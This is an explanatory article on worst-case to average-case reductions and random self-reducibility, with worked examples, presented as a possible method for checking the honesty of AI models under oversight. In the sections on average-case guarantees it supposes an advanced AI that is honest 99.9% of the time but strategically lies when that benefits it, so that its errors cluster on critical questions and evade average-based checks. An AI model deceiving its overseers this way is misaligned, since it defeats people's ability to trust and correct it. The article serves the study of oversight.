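# Worst-case to average-case reductions for AI oversight

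## What is missing when an AI is honest on average?

A worst-case to average-case reduction is a technique from computational complexity theory that uses a program that is right on most inputs to build a procedure that is right on every input with high probability. AI safety researchers face a similar gap, because they can train a model to answer truthfully on most of the questions its training covers, but they cannot conclude from this that its answer to a particular question is truthful. It is an open question how far these reductions can close that gap, since theorists designed them for numbers and matrices, while people ask an AI questions in ordinary language.

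### Training under oversight

In oversight training, a model answers a question, a judge (a person, or another model standing in for one) scores the answer, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Once the model knows more than the judge, the judge may reward a convincing falsehood. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes addressing this problem by training two AI agents against each other. The agents take turns making short statements about a question, and a human then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The hope is that an opponent will point out flaws that the judge alone would have missed.

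Even if the judge never errs, training cannot deliver certainty, because it uses a finite number of questions. These are drawn from a probability distribution D, the training distribution, and learning theory (the mathematics of what one can infer from samples) bounds how often the model will fail on further questions from D. A question with a probability of one in ten billion under D will almost surely be absent from a sample of a million. A model that would lie in reply to it then gets the same scores as one that would not, so training cannot distinguish them. Models do generalise, so the model may well answer the unseen question correctly, but the theory does not guarantee it. *Reliability Evaluation of Individual Predictions* (2022) states that a trained model comes with a guarantee of good performance on average over the distribution, but not necessarily at a specific query. UK AISI,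 the British government's AI Security Institute, therefore expects learning theory to give a success rate of 1−ε for honesty training, where ε is small but greater than zero.

### Two kinds of guarantee

The number ε is the error rate: the probability that the model's answer to a question from D is wrong or dishonest. Write f(x) for the true answer to a question x, and A(x) for the model's answer. An average-case guarantee is then a bound of the form

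Pr[A(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε, where x is a random question from D.

A per-question guarantee, which complexity theorists call a worst-case guarantee, has a different form:

for every question x, Pr[final answer ≠ f(x)] ≤ δ.

In the first line, the probability is mostly about which question comes up. In the second line, the question is fixed, and the only randomness comes from the model's sampling and the overseer's random choices while querying it. The second bound therefore holds even for a question that an adversary picked after studying the model.

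The first guarantee implies little about most individual questions. If a question x has probability D(x), it contributes D(x) times the chance that the model gets x wrong to the error rate. That product cannot exceed ε, so the chance of a wrong answer to x is at most ε/D(x), which is informative only if D(x) is larger than ε. With an error rate of 0.1%, the guarantee constrains the answer to a question only if that exact question makes up more than 0.1% of the training distribution, and hardly any question that someone would want to ask an advanced AI is that common.

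Both definitions treat a sincere mistake and a lie alike, as a mismatch between A(x) and f(x). However, UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes honesty as necessary but not sufficient for correctness. Complexity theory mostly provides tools for correctness, which is the stricter requirement. A formal definition of honesty that allowed for ignorance might be easier to satisfy, and UK AISI lists finding one as an open problem.

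### A thousand errors in a million answers

A model with an error rate of 0.1% on D is expected to get 1,000 of a million questions from D wrong. Suppose 1,000 of the million questions are critical, such as whether a piece of code is safe to run or whether an experiment's data are genuine. If the errors fall at random, about one of the critical answers will be wrong. But a model that gets all 1,000 critical questions wrong and the other 999,000 right has the same error rate, so the average-case guarantee doesn't rule it out.

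An overseer who can recognise the critical questions in advance, and who knows the right answers to some of them, can test the model on those separately. This is worth doing where possible, but it fails when nobody can predict which questions will matter, or when nobody can check the answers. The second problem is why people want scalable oversight methods.

More testing on D does not help either. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) uses a standard bound, under which the error rate measured on n test questions differs from the true rate by more than a margin m with probability at most 2e^(−2nm²). Ten thousand questions fix the error rate to within two percentage points, and 40,000 fix it to within one, with less than a 0.1% chance of being further off. By the same formula, a margin of a tenth of a point takes nearly four million questions. Fewer are needed when errors are rare,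 because a model with an error rate above 0.1% would get 7,000 test questions right in a row less than once in a thousand attempts. Either way, the overseer gets a more precise estimate of ε but learns almost nothing about which questions the model gets wrong.

Even rare errors can occur where they matter most. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* warns that safety arguments based on average behaviour give little assurance if an attacker can force the model into rare but unsafe states. The important questions may also be the difficult ones, in which case errors concentrate there without anyone intending it. Standard learning theory treats failures as random draws from the underlying distribution, but UK AISI considers the worst case for safety to be an advanced model that could strategically control where they occur. Such a model would be honest 99.9% of the time and lie only when it benefits from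 lying.

The errors might also be mostly inconsequential. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) think it plausible that human judges err less when an error would be more severe, though their safety argument conservatively assumes the worst outcome from every error. How much the errors matter also depends on how the model is used. A thousand bad suggestions among a million may be tolerable if each does little damage and people can correct the model as they go, but the same error rate is not reassuring if a single wrong answer could lead to the release of a dangerous system.

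An ordinary user faces the same problem on a smaller scale. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) describe a student, Bob, who asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. Bob knows that the model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks, but he can't conclude from this that 42 is right. They propose training the model to prove each answer to a verifier, a fixed and trusted algorithm that queries the model and then accepts or rejects the answer. On every input, the verifier rejects a wrong answer with high probability, whatever the model does. The model's ability to produce acceptable proofs still holds only on average, so Bob will sometimes be left without an accepted answer.

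This is a per-question guarantee, and where a verifier exists it is probably the better tool. But someone has to construct a verifier for each kind of question and prove that it works. That is feasible for algebra, but nobody knows how to write a verifier that checks whether a research plan contains subtle sabotage. Reductions instead use the model's answers to other questions, most of which are correct.

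### Reductions and oracles

A reduction is a procedure that solves one problem with the help of a solver for another. Suppose someone owns a program that squares numbers and wants to multiply x by y. Since

xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²) / 2,

three uses of the squaring program and a little arithmetic are enough. For 7 times 5 the program returns 144, 49 and 25, and half of 144 − 49 − 25 is 35. Complexity theorists call the squaring program an oracle in this setting. To query an oracle is to hand it an input and read its output, without inspecting how it works. The notion suits a large AI model well, since an overseer can put as many questions to the model as the budget allows but understands little of the computation behind the answers.

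Any reduction can be used to argue that one problem is easy or that another is hard. The formula above shows that anyone who can square easily can also multiply easily. It also shows that if multiplication were hard, squaring would be hard too.

The same holds for worst-case to average-case reductions. In the general form given in *A New View on Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* (2013), such a reduction is an efficient algorithm that solves one problem in the worst case by using an oracle that is correct on average for another. "On average" has no meaning without a distribution, so Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008), in *Average-Case Complexity*, always pair a problem with a distribution over its inputs. They count an algorithm as good for the pair if the inputs on which it fails have low total probability.

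Cryptographers use these reductions to prove hardness. A cryptographic system generates its keys at random, so it needs a problem that is hard in random instances, not just in a few. *Post-Quantum Security* (2024) uses factoring as an example. Finding a prime factor is hard for some numbers, but half of all numbers are even and have the obvious factor 2. *Structured lattices and their applications to security* (2026) explains that cryptographers want a reduction because it shows that random instances are likely to be as hard as the hardest ones.

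The best-known examples concern lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. *Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for SIS over integers* (2026) constructs a random problem and shows that anyone who could solve it with non-negligible probability could also find a set of short, independent vectors in every n-dimensional integer lattice. The length of these vectors would be within a factor of roughly n^1.5 of the shortest possible. Cryptographers believe that no efficient algorithm can find such vectors in every lattice, so they infer that none can solve the random problem either. The argument is by contradiction, and nobody expects to run the reduction.

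Someone who already has a mostly correct program can read the same kind of theorem as a repair method. *Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions via Additive Combinatorics* (Asadi, Golovnev and colleagues, 2022) describes both readings and gives an example of the second. Its reduction takes a program that multiplies two n-by-n matrices correctly for only a fraction α of all possible pairs, where α may be as low as 1%, and turns it into one that multiplies every pair correctly with probability at least 1 − δ. The new program takes longer to run. When the matrix entries come from a large enough finite number system, the running time grows in proportion to 1/(δα⁴), and for α = 1% the α⁴ alone contributes a factor of 100 million. In *Hardness Self-Amplification in Linear Algebra and Fine-Grained Cryptography* (2026), the running time is on the order of (T + n²)/α times log(1/δ), where T is the running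 time of the original program, so the corresponding factor is 100. That reduction produces candidate answers and discards the wrong ones with random checks. If the number system has q elements, a wrong candidate passes all s checks with probability at most 1 in q^s.

Programs that fail on 99% of inputs are the difficult case. Asadi, Golovnev and colleagues (2022) point out in *Quantum Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for All Linear Problems* that simple self-correction is enough for a number of problems when the program is already right on 99% of inputs. An AI with an error rate of 0.1% would easily meet that threshold, but the questions it answers may lack the structure that the reductions need. Matrices can be added together and taken apart by exact rules, and the reductions depend on such rules. Asadi and colleagues also caution that, even for well-defined computational problems,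 it is unclear in general whether this kind of correction is possible.

The repair reading is the useful one for oversight, because an overseer has a model that is honest on most of D and needs an honest answer to one specific question. Four approaches are worth trying. The overseer can rerandomize the question, replacing it with random questions whose answers together determine the answer to the original. The overseer can also hide the question, so that the model cannot identify which of its answers matters. A third approach is to check the answer against the model's answers to other questions, because true answers have to be consistent with each other. Finally, the overseer can give more weight in training to the questions on which the model fails or seems likely to fail.

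## How does a random self-reduction make a mostly correct program right on every input?

An overseer can rerandomize a question only with a formula that links its true answer to the true answers to other questions. Arithmetic has many such formulas. Suppose a program that multiplies numbers by 7 is right on most numbers but wrong on x, the one the overseer needs. The overseer can pick a random number r, query the program on x + r and on r, and subtract the second answer from the first. Since 7(x + r) − 7r = 7x, the result is right whenever both answers are. Each query on its own is a random number, and the program is right on most numbers, so it is probably right on both.

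The formula is a random self-reduction, and the procedure that uses it to repair the program is a self-corrector.

### Query functions and a recovery function

Erata, Paradise and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Randomized Reductions*, a paper on finding such formulas automatically, give a precise definition. Let X be the set of possible inputs. A random self-reduction has k query functions q₁, …, q_k, each of which turns the input x and a random value r into a new input uᵢ = qᵢ(x, r). It also has a recovery function p, which combines the answers. Two conditions must hold for every x:

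f(x) = p(x, r, f(u₁), …, f(u_k)) for every value of r, and

each uᵢ is uniformly distributed over X when r is uniformly random.

In the example there are two query functions, x + r and r, and the recovery function is subtraction.

The second condition applies to each query separately, so the queries may be correlated. Here they are strongly correlated, because anyone who sees both x + r and r can subtract to find x. This matters to an overseer who wants to hide the question from the model, but it doesn't affect the repair, which only requires that no single query is more likely than average to land on an input where the program fails.

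Feigenbaum and Fortnow use a looser definition in *On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets*. A query can have any distribution that depends only on the length of x, and the recovery function has to give the right value for only three quarters of the random choices. They prove that repeating such a reduction 24t times and taking the most common result gives a wrong answer with probability at most 2^(−t). For t = 20, that means 480 repetitions and a failure probability of at most about one in a million. The program has to be mostly right on the distribution that the queries follow. In the examples below, the queries and the training distribution D are both uniform, so the error rate ε is the fraction of inputs on which the program is wrong.

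Without a further requirement, a "self-corrector" could ignore the program and compute f itself. Warmbrand's *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (2003) therefore requires the corrector to do something measurably different from computing f, and to take at most a constant factor longer than the program. The example qualifies because subtraction is easier than multiplication. An overseer who is weaker than the model likewise needs a recovery step simple enough to carry out without the model's help.

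### From encryption to program repair

Erata and colleagues trace the idea to Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, who used it in 1984 to show that certain encryption schemes are hard to break on average if the underlying problem is hard in the worst case. Feigenbaum and Fortnow also trace it to early cryptography, but credit the first formal definition to Abadi, Feigenbaum and Kilian, who studied reductions that make a single random query.

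Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld also used random self-reductions, to correct faulty programs. They were thinking of ordinary software, such as fast numerical routines whose code is too intricate to trust. A proof that such a program is correct is nearly always far more complex than the program, as Warmbrand notes, and nobody can test every input. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld showed that any function f with a random self-reduction also has a self-corrector, which uses the program only as an oracle, so the same corrector works for any program that is supposed to compute f, including one written years later.

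At about the same time, Richard Lipton showed that polynomials have random self-reductions. Beaver and Feigenbaum had already found the construction, according to Feigenbaum and Fortnow, but had described it in terms of arithmetic circuits and used it to hide inputs from oracles. Every self-corrector known by 1994 relied on some form of random self-reduction. In *Two Remarks on Self-Correctability versus Random-Self-Reducibility* (1994), Feigenbaum, Fortnow and Naik called it an important open question whether a function without a random self-reduction could have a self-corrector.

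### The linear case

Here, a function f is linear if f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b) for all inputs a and b. Therefore, f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for all inputs x and r.

For example, take f(x) = 7x modulo 101, the remainder when 7x is divided by 101, with inputs from 0 to 100. Suppose we need f(20), which is 39, but the program returns 0 for that input and is right on all the others. Its error rate is 1/101, just under 1%. With r = 50, the corrector queries the program on 20 + 50 = 70 and on 50. The program returns 86 and 47, and their difference is 39, the correct value of f(20).

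A trial fails for only two of the 101 possible values of r. If r = 0, then x + r is 20, and if r = 20, the second query is 20. The probability of failure is therefore 2/101, slightly less than 2%.

The general proof follows the same count. Adding a fixed x to every number modulo 101 merely shifts them round a circle, so each value y comes from exactly one r, namely y − x. If r is uniformly random, x + r is too. The program is therefore wrong on x + r with probability at most ε, and wrong on r with probability at most ε. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities, which gives

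Pr[one trial fails] ≤ 2ε.

The union bound holds however the two events are correlated, so the definition doesn't need to specify how the queries are correlated. It also doesn't matter which inputs the program gets wrong. If the program fails on 1% of inputs, a trial still succeeds at least 98% of the time, even if an adversary has made sure that x is one of those inputs. In *Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks*, Erata, Chiu and colleagues (2024) use this result, which they derive from Lipton, to protect cryptographic devices from attackers who induce errors with voltage glitches.

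Repetition lowers the failure probability further. Suppose the corrector runs 15 trials, each with a new random r, and returns the most common result. This result can be wrong only if at least eight trials fail. There are 6,435 ways to choose eight trials out of 15, and any particular eight all fail with probability at most 0.02⁸, or 2.56 × 10⁻¹⁴, so the probability of a wrong result is at most 1.65 × 10⁻¹⁰. The exact binomial probability at a failure rate of 2% is about 1.45 × 10⁻¹⁰. For any x, then, 30 queries to a program with a 1% error rate give a wrong answer less than once in six billion runs. Each trial needs a new r because, if the program is wrong on x, querying it 15 times on x itself would produce the same wrong answer every time.

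The MIT course notes *Testing & Correcting Linear Functions* start from a weaker program, which is right on at least 7/8 of inputs. Each trial then succeeds with probability at least 3/4, and the number of trials needed for a failure probability of δ grows only in proportion to log(1/δ). Multiplication modulo R works similarly, except that the corrector splits both factors at random, x into x₁ + x₂ and y into y₁ + y₂, and adds the four products. Each trial now makes four queries, so it succeeds with probability at least 3/4 if the program is wrong on at most 1/16 of inputs. Warmbrand's version uses 12 ln(1/δ) trials, so a failure probability of one in a million takes 166 trials and 664 queries.

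### Polynomials

Linear functions are a very small class. Lipton's result covers polynomials, which can express much more, and requires more queries as the degree rises.

Take f(x) = x² + 3x + 1 modulo 11, and suppose someone needs f(5). The corrector picks a random r, say 4, and queries the program on 5 + r, 5 + 2r and 5 + 3r, which are 9, 2 and 6 modulo 11. A correct program returns 10, 0 and 0. The corrector combines them as

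3·10 − 3·0 + 0 = 30,

which is 8 modulo 11. Direct calculation gives the same result: 25 + 15 + 1 = 41, which is also 8 modulo 11.

The multipliers 3, −3 and 1 come from interpolation. Write g(t) = f(5 + 4t), so that g(0) is the value the corrector must compute and g(1), g(2) and g(3) are the values it queries. Since f has degree 2, g has degree at most 2, and three points determine such a polynomial. Here g(t) = 5t² + 8t + 8 modulo 11, so g(0) = 8. The corrector doesn't need to find g, because every polynomial of degree at most 2 satisfies g(0) = 3g(1) − 3g(2) + g(3). For degree d, *Self-correcting polynomial programs* (Noubir and Nussbaumer, 1996) gives the multiplier of the i-th answer as (−1)^(i+1) times the binomial coefficient "d + 1 choose i". These multipliers are the same for every polynomial of that degree, so someone can correct a program for f knowing only the degree of f.

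The method is nearly the same with several variables, and Sudan, Redlich and Saraf (2007) describe it geometrically in *Lecture 16*. The input is a point a with m coordinates. The corrector picks a random point b and queries the program at a + b, a + 2b, ..., a + (d + 1)b, which all lie on a line through a. On that line, f(a + tb) is a polynomial in t of degree at most d, so d + 1 correct values determine it, and its value at t = 0 is f(a). The number system has to be a finite field (one where division works, such as the integers modulo a prime) with more than d + 1 elements, so that the line has enough different points.

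The number of variables does not affect the number of queries. A polynomial of degree 5 in 100 variables can have 96,560,646 coefficients, but six correct answers are enough to find its value at any one point.

For each t other than 0, the point a + tb is uniformly random when b is. The program is therefore wrong at any particular query with probability at most ε, and the union bound over d + 1 queries gives

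Pr[one trial fails] ≤ (d + 1)ε.

Sudan and colleagues apply this to the permanent, a function of an n-by-n matrix that resembles the determinant without the minus signs. It is a polynomial of degree n in the matrix's n² entries. Suppose a program computes it correctly for all but 1/n² of matrices. For n = 100, the error rate is 1 in 10,000 and each trial makes 101 queries, so a trial fails with probability at most 1.01%.

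Correcting a polynomial of higher degree requires a more accurate program. At an error rate of 1%, a polynomial of degree 20 takes 21 queries per trial, so the bound on each trial's failure probability is 21%. A majority of 15 such trials is wrong at most 0.6% of the time, which is far worse than in the linear case but still useful. At degree 49 the bound reaches 50%, and majority voting no longer guarantees anything. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld's version requires an error rate of at most 1/(4(d + 1)), which keeps each trial's failure probability at or below a quarter.

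Noubir and Nussbaumer prove that the corrector needs at least d + 1 queries, however it chooses them. Suppose it has correct values of f at only d points, none of them x. Some polynomial of degree d is zero at all d points but not at x. Adding a nonzero multiple of this polynomial to f changes f(x) without changing the values at the d points, so those values are consistent with every possible value of f(x).

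The union bound also covers reductions that choose later queries based on earlier answers. In these reductions, as Feigenbaum, Fortnow and colleagues point out in *The Power of Adaptiveness and Additional Queries in Random-Self-Reductions*, a wrong early answer can change the distribution of later queries. The bound still holds because each query that the corrector would make if every answer were right has the proper distribution. The program is therefore wrong on at least one of these k queries with probability at most kε. Otherwise, the corrector makes exactly these queries, receives right answers and returns the correct result.

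### Tolerating wrong answers within a trial

Plain interpolation needs every answer in a trial to be right. If the program in the example returned 1 instead of 0 for the query 2, the corrector would get 30 − 3 + 0 = 27, which is 5 modulo 11 instead of 8. But the corrector can make more queries than it needs and use the extra answers to find the errors. The table extends the example to five points on the same line.

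| t | Query, 5 + 4t modulo 11 | True answer | Program's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 | 8 |

The polynomial 5t² + 8t + 8 agrees with four of the program's five answers. No other polynomial of degree at most 2 can, because a second one would agree with the first on at least three points, and two different polynomials of degree at most 2 agree on at most two. So the corrector looks for the polynomial that fits four answers, ignores the fifth answer, and returns the constant term, 8.

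This is the same task as decoding a Reed–Solomon code, an error-correcting code that stores a message as the values of a low-degree polynomial. If at most e of the n answers are wrong and n is at least d + 1 + 2e, where d is the degree, the right polynomial is the only one that fits all but e of the answers. For degree 20 and 200 queries, up to 89 answers can be wrong. A program with a 10% error rate gives 20 wrong answers on average. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can far exceed its average, the chance of 90 or more wrong answers is at most 20/90, or about 22%. That is low enough for a majority vote over repeated trials to work. Plain interpolation needs all 21 of its answers to be right. At this error rate, its failure bound would be 210%, which is useless because no probability exceeds 100%. Even if the errors were independent, all 21 answers would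 be right only 11% of the time. With enough points on the line, the error-correcting argument works for any error rate below 25%, whatever the degree.

When there are more errors than this, several polynomials may fit equally well. *Improved Decoding of Reed–Solomon and Algebraic-Geometry Codes* (Guruswami and Sudan, 1999) treats decoding as finding all polynomials that fit all but e of the points. A corrector given this list still has to work out which polynomial is right.

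Decoding takes more computation than interpolation, and Noubir and Nussbaumer propose a compromise that takes less than decoding. Their corrector makes d + 2 queries, one more than interpolation needs, and checks whether the first answer matches the value interpolated from the others. In the example, the answers for t = 2, 3 and 4 give 3·1 − 3·0 + 10 = 13, or 2 modulo 11, for t = 1. The program returned 10, so the corrector discards all four answers and picks a new r. A single wrong answer always produces a mismatch, but two or more can cancel out. By their calculations, this method needs significantly fewer queries than majority voting for the same reliability and tolerates higher error rates.

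### What the proof assumes

These guarantees hold for every input and every arrangement of errors, but they depend on four conditions that are easy to overlook when the "program" is a piece of arithmetic software.

The program must be fixed before the corrector makes its random choices. An adversary may design the program, study the corrector's code and then choose the worst x, but must do all this before anyone draws r. Otherwise the adversary could put errors exactly where the corrector will query. Fifteen linear trials use only 30 queries, so with a million possible inputs, an adversary who knew the queries in advance could make the program wrong on all 30 with an error rate of only 0.003%. In their work on cryptographic devices, Erata and colleagues similarly assume that each fault an attacker injects is independent of the others, because an attacker who could time a glitch to hit one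 query in most of the trials could keep the right answer from winning a majority. The program may also sample its answers, as language models do. The union bound still holds as long as ε includes the randomness of the sampling.

The program must also keep no memory between queries. Consider a program for 7x modulo 101 that stores the previous query and adds 1 to its answer whenever the new query is exactly 20 higher. On independent random queries this happens about once in 101 times, so tests would show an error rate of about 1%. But a corrector computing f(20) queries r and then r + 20 in every trial. The second answer is always 1 too high, so all 15 trials give 40 instead of 39, and taking a majority vote doesn't correct the error. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld's *Program Result Checking against Adaptive Programs and in Cryptographic Settings* (1989) deals with programs of this kind. The simplest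 remedy is to restart the program from the same state before each query, or to send the queries to separate copies that cannot communicate.

Each input must have only one right answer, because f is a function. Suppose users would accept either 7x or 7x + 1. A program that switches between the two would be acceptable on every input, but the corrector could subtract 7r + 1 from 7(x + r) and get 7x − 1, which users would not accept. The votes may also be split between several values. The theorem therefore covers questions with several good answers only if a rule first picks one of them.

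Someone also has to know that ε is small. The linear corrector needs an error rate below 25% for the union bound to guarantee that trials succeed more often than they fail, and agreement among the trials does not mean the rate is that low. A program that computes 8x instead of 7x is wrong on every input except 0, yet all its trials for x = 20 agree on 59. An overseer who has trusted answers to random questions can use them to estimate ε. For an overseer who has none, Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld pair each corrector with a self-tester, which checks known relations between the program's own answers on random inputs. Warmbrand describes a self-tester for multiplication modulo R that, with high probability, passes every program with an error rate of at most 1/864 and fails every program with an error rate of at least 1/16. Programs in between may pass or fail. Because the corrector tolerates error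 rates up to 1/16, a program that passes is very likely one it can repair.

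## Which problems have random self-reductions, and which probably do not?

Linear functions and polynomials have random self-reductions because exact equations link their values at different inputs. Several other problems have such equations, including some that cryptographers have long relied on. There is good evidence that NP-complete problems, which include many practical search and scheduling tasks, have no random self-reductions of the usual kind.

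### Problems with a group structure

The discrete logarithm problem has a simple random self-reduction. Given a prime p, a base g and a number h, the problem is to find the exponent k for which g^k equals h modulo p. Suppose p = 11 and g = 2, whose powers run through all ten nonzero numbers modulo 11, and someone needs the logarithm of 9. The corrector picks a random exponent, say 7, and multiplies 9 by 2⁷. Since 2⁷ is 7 modulo 11, the product is 63, which is 8 modulo 11. The program returns 3 for this query, because 2³ = 8, and the corrector subtracts 7 to get −4. The powers of 2 repeat every ten steps modulo 11, so −4 is equivalent to 6, and 2⁶ = 64 is 9 modulo 11.

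The query is a uniformly random nonzero number whatever h is, so a trial fails with probability at most ε. The corrector can check each result by computing the power, so it can repeat trials until a result passes instead of taking a majority vote. This takes about 100 trials on average even if the program is right on only 1% of inputs.

Quadratic residuosity is the problem of deciding whether a number is a square modulo N, where N is the product of two secret primes. For N = 21, the numbers 1, 4 and 16 are squares, while 5, 17 and 20 are non-squares that pass the standard quick test for ruling out other non-squares. Multiplying by a random square keeps squares square and non-squares non-square, so a program that is wrong on every non-square would still be wrong on every query about one. The corrector therefore also flips a coin and, on heads, multiplies by 20, which swaps the two groups and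 makes all six numbers equally likely as queries. To test 5, it might multiply by 4 to get 20, flip heads, and multiply by 20 to get 400, which is 1 modulo 21. If the program outputs that 1 is a square, the corrector reverses the answer to account for the swap and concludes that 5 is not a square.

The order of multiplication matters in some groups, such as the shuffles of a pack of cards. Suppose the problem is to find the combined effect g₁g₂…gₙ of n given shuffles. The reduction in *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) picks random shuffles h₀, h₁, …, hₙ and replaces each gᵢ with hᵢ₋₁⁻¹gᵢhᵢ, where h⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes h. When the program multiplies the new shuffles, every h except h₀ and hₙ cancels with its inverse, leaving h₀⁻¹(g₁g₂…gₙ)hₙ. The corrector then multiplies by h₀ on the left and hₙ⁻¹ on the right to recover g₁g₂…gₙ. The new shuffles are independent and uniformly random, so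 the query carries no information about the original sequence.

### Partial structure

In the first two examples, the corrector randomizes only part of the input, leaving the prime p, the base g, and the modulus N fixed. A program could be wrong about every number modulo one particular N and still have a low error rate over random choices of N, and the reduction would not correct those errors.

Linear systems have the same difficulty. The task is to find x such that Mx = y, for a given matrix M and vector y. Randomizing y takes little computation. The corrector picks a random vector z, queries the program on y + Mz, and subtracts z from the answer. Randomizing M by multiplying it with a random matrix would be too slow. *Hardness Self-Amplification in Linear Algebra and Fine-Grained Cryptography* instead changes M in many small random steps, each of which takes only about n² operations. The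 resulting solver works for every y and for all but an extremely small fraction of matrices M, on which it may fail. The paper's main open problem is whether a reduction can cover those matrices too, without cryptographic assumptions. Matrix multiplication has a full reduction because its outputs are low-degree polynomials in its inputs, a structure that solving a linear system lacks.

Even for a linear problem, a corrector needs a reasonably accurate program. *Improved Quantum Random Self-Reduction for Linear Problems* (Asadi, Hirahara and Shimizu, 2026) studies computing Mx for a fixed matrix M, which includes the discrete Fourier transform. If the program is right on more than three quarters of inputs, the simple method of the last section works. At lower accuracy it can fail. Suppose all entries are 0 or 1 with arithmetic modulo 2, and M is zero except for an unknown, nonzero first row.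 A program that always returns the zero vector is then right on exactly half of all inputs, whatever the first row is. Querying this program can never reveal Mx, so the corrector needs access to M itself. With that access and a quantum computer, Asadi and colleagues correct programs that are right on any constant fraction of inputs. If the program takes roughly n steps, their corrector takes roughly n^(4/3), compared with n² for direct multiplication.

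Closely related problems can also differ in whether they seem to allow a random self-reduction. Decoding a classical linear code means recovering a message after noise has flipped some of its encoded bits, and this problem has a random self-reduction under certain assumptions about the worst-case input. *Average-Case Complexity of Quantum Stabilizer Decoding* (Khesin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) identifies serious obstacles to a random self-reduction for the quantum counterpart. An operation that fully randomizes the input spreads the noise until the message can't be recovered, and the paper proves that sparser operations don't randomize the input enough. A reduction would need an unusual form, if one exists at all.

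### Very hard problems can have reductions

Even hard problems can have random self-reductions. The permanent, for example, is at least as hard to compute as any problem in NP, but it is a polynomial, so interpolation can correct errors in computing it. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof in November 2026 that circuits built from additions and multiplications need more than polynomially many operations to compute the permanent. The only exceptions are number systems in which 1 + 1 = 0, where the permanent equals the determinant.

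Some still harder problems also have random self-reductions. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable using memory polynomial in the input length, with no limit on time. EXP is the class solvable in exponential time. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it. *A New View on Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* notes that random self-reductions show certain PSPACE-complete and EXP-complete problems are as hard on average as in the worst case.

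These reductions work by turning a yes-or-no function into a polynomial. For example, "a or b" equals a + b − ab when a and b are 0 or 1. The polynomial also has values at other points, such as 5 + 7 − 35 = −23, or 10 modulo 11, for a = 5 and b = 7. These extra points have no meaning in logic, but the corrector can query them at random. For a function of n bits, the value at one new point can depend on all 2^n original values. An algorithm with polynomial memory can add these up one at a time, and an algorithm with exponential time can also compute the sum, so in either case the extended problem stays in the same class as the original. As far as anyone knows, extending an NP problem this way generally leads to a harder problem outside NP.

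### The barrier for NP-complete problems

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding a clique of 300 Facebook users, meaning a group who are all friends with each other. Anyone can check a proposed group by looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find one that is much faster than trying all groups. The clique problem is NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP.

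The polynomial hierarchy extends NP to questions with any fixed number of alternating "there is" and "for every" quantifiers, such as whether a game has a move that wins against every reply. If the hierarchy collapsed to its third level, three quantifiers would be enough to express every question in it. Most complexity theorists consider this unlikely.

Feigenbaum and Fortnow proved that the hierarchy would collapse in this way if any NP-complete problem had a nonadaptive random self-reduction, one that chooses all its queries before receiving any answers. Their proof uses the reduction to establish "no" answers, which are usually hard to prove briefly. For example, a clique is itself proof that a graph contains one, but there is usually no short proof available that a graph has no clique of a given size.

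Suppose a powerful but untrustworthy prover wants to convince a weak verifier that a network x contains no clique of the required size. The verifier chooses the random values for, say, a million runs of the reduction on x, with ten queries each. The prover has to answer all ten million queries and supply a clique with every "yes", so it can lie only by answering "no".

The verifier catches these lies by counting "yes" answers. The queries have the same distribution for every x of a given length, so the expected share of "yes" answers is a single number that the verifier can be told in advance. Suppose it is 30%. The true number of "yes" answers is then almost always within 15,000 of three million, and the verifier rejects if the prover gives fewer than 2,985,000. The prover can therefore lie about at most 30,000 queries and still pass, which spoils at most 3% of the runs. The verifier picks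 one run at random and uses its result, which is probably correct. "No" answers would then have short proofs too, given one number for each input length, and this would make the hierarchy collapse.

Bogdanov and Trevisan extended the barrier to all nonadaptive worst-case to average-case reductions from an NP-complete problem to a problem in NP that work with any sufficiently accurate oracle. These reductions may query a different problem, and the distribution of their queries may depend on x. The share of "yes" answers then also depends on x, so nobody can supply it in advance.

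The verifier can estimate the share by hiding the reduction's queries among random ones. Suppose no query is more than B times likelier under the reduction than under the uniform distribution. The verifier mixes the reduction's queries with B times as many uniformly random ones. Any query is then at least as likely to be random as to come from the reduction, so a prover who lies about the reduction's queries must also lie about random queries, for which the verifier knows the right share. Some reductions make certain queries more than B times likelier, but these make up at most a fraction 1/B of all possible queries. The verifier makes the prover identify them and prove that they are that likely, then treats their answers as "no". If B is large enough, the reduction tolerates this many errors.

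The lattice reductions that cryptographers rely on don't contradict either theorem. *A New View on Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* points out that the worst-case problems in these reductions lie in both NP and coNP, meaning that both "yes" and "no" answers have short proofs. They are therefore unlikely to be NP-complete. The same is true of quadratic residuosity, since anyone who knows the prime factors of N can check either answer.

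### What the barriers leave open

The theorems have to be conditional because if P, the class of problems with efficient algorithms, were equal to NP, a corrector could solve any NP problem itself and ignore the program. Fortnow described P versus NP as still open on December 3, 2026. Aaronson lowered his confidence that the two differ from 97% to 95% after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain NP-complete problems take to solve, and raised it to 96% after the result on the permanent. Confidence that the hierarchy doesn't collapse should be no higher than confidence that P and NP differ, because P = NP would collapse all of it.

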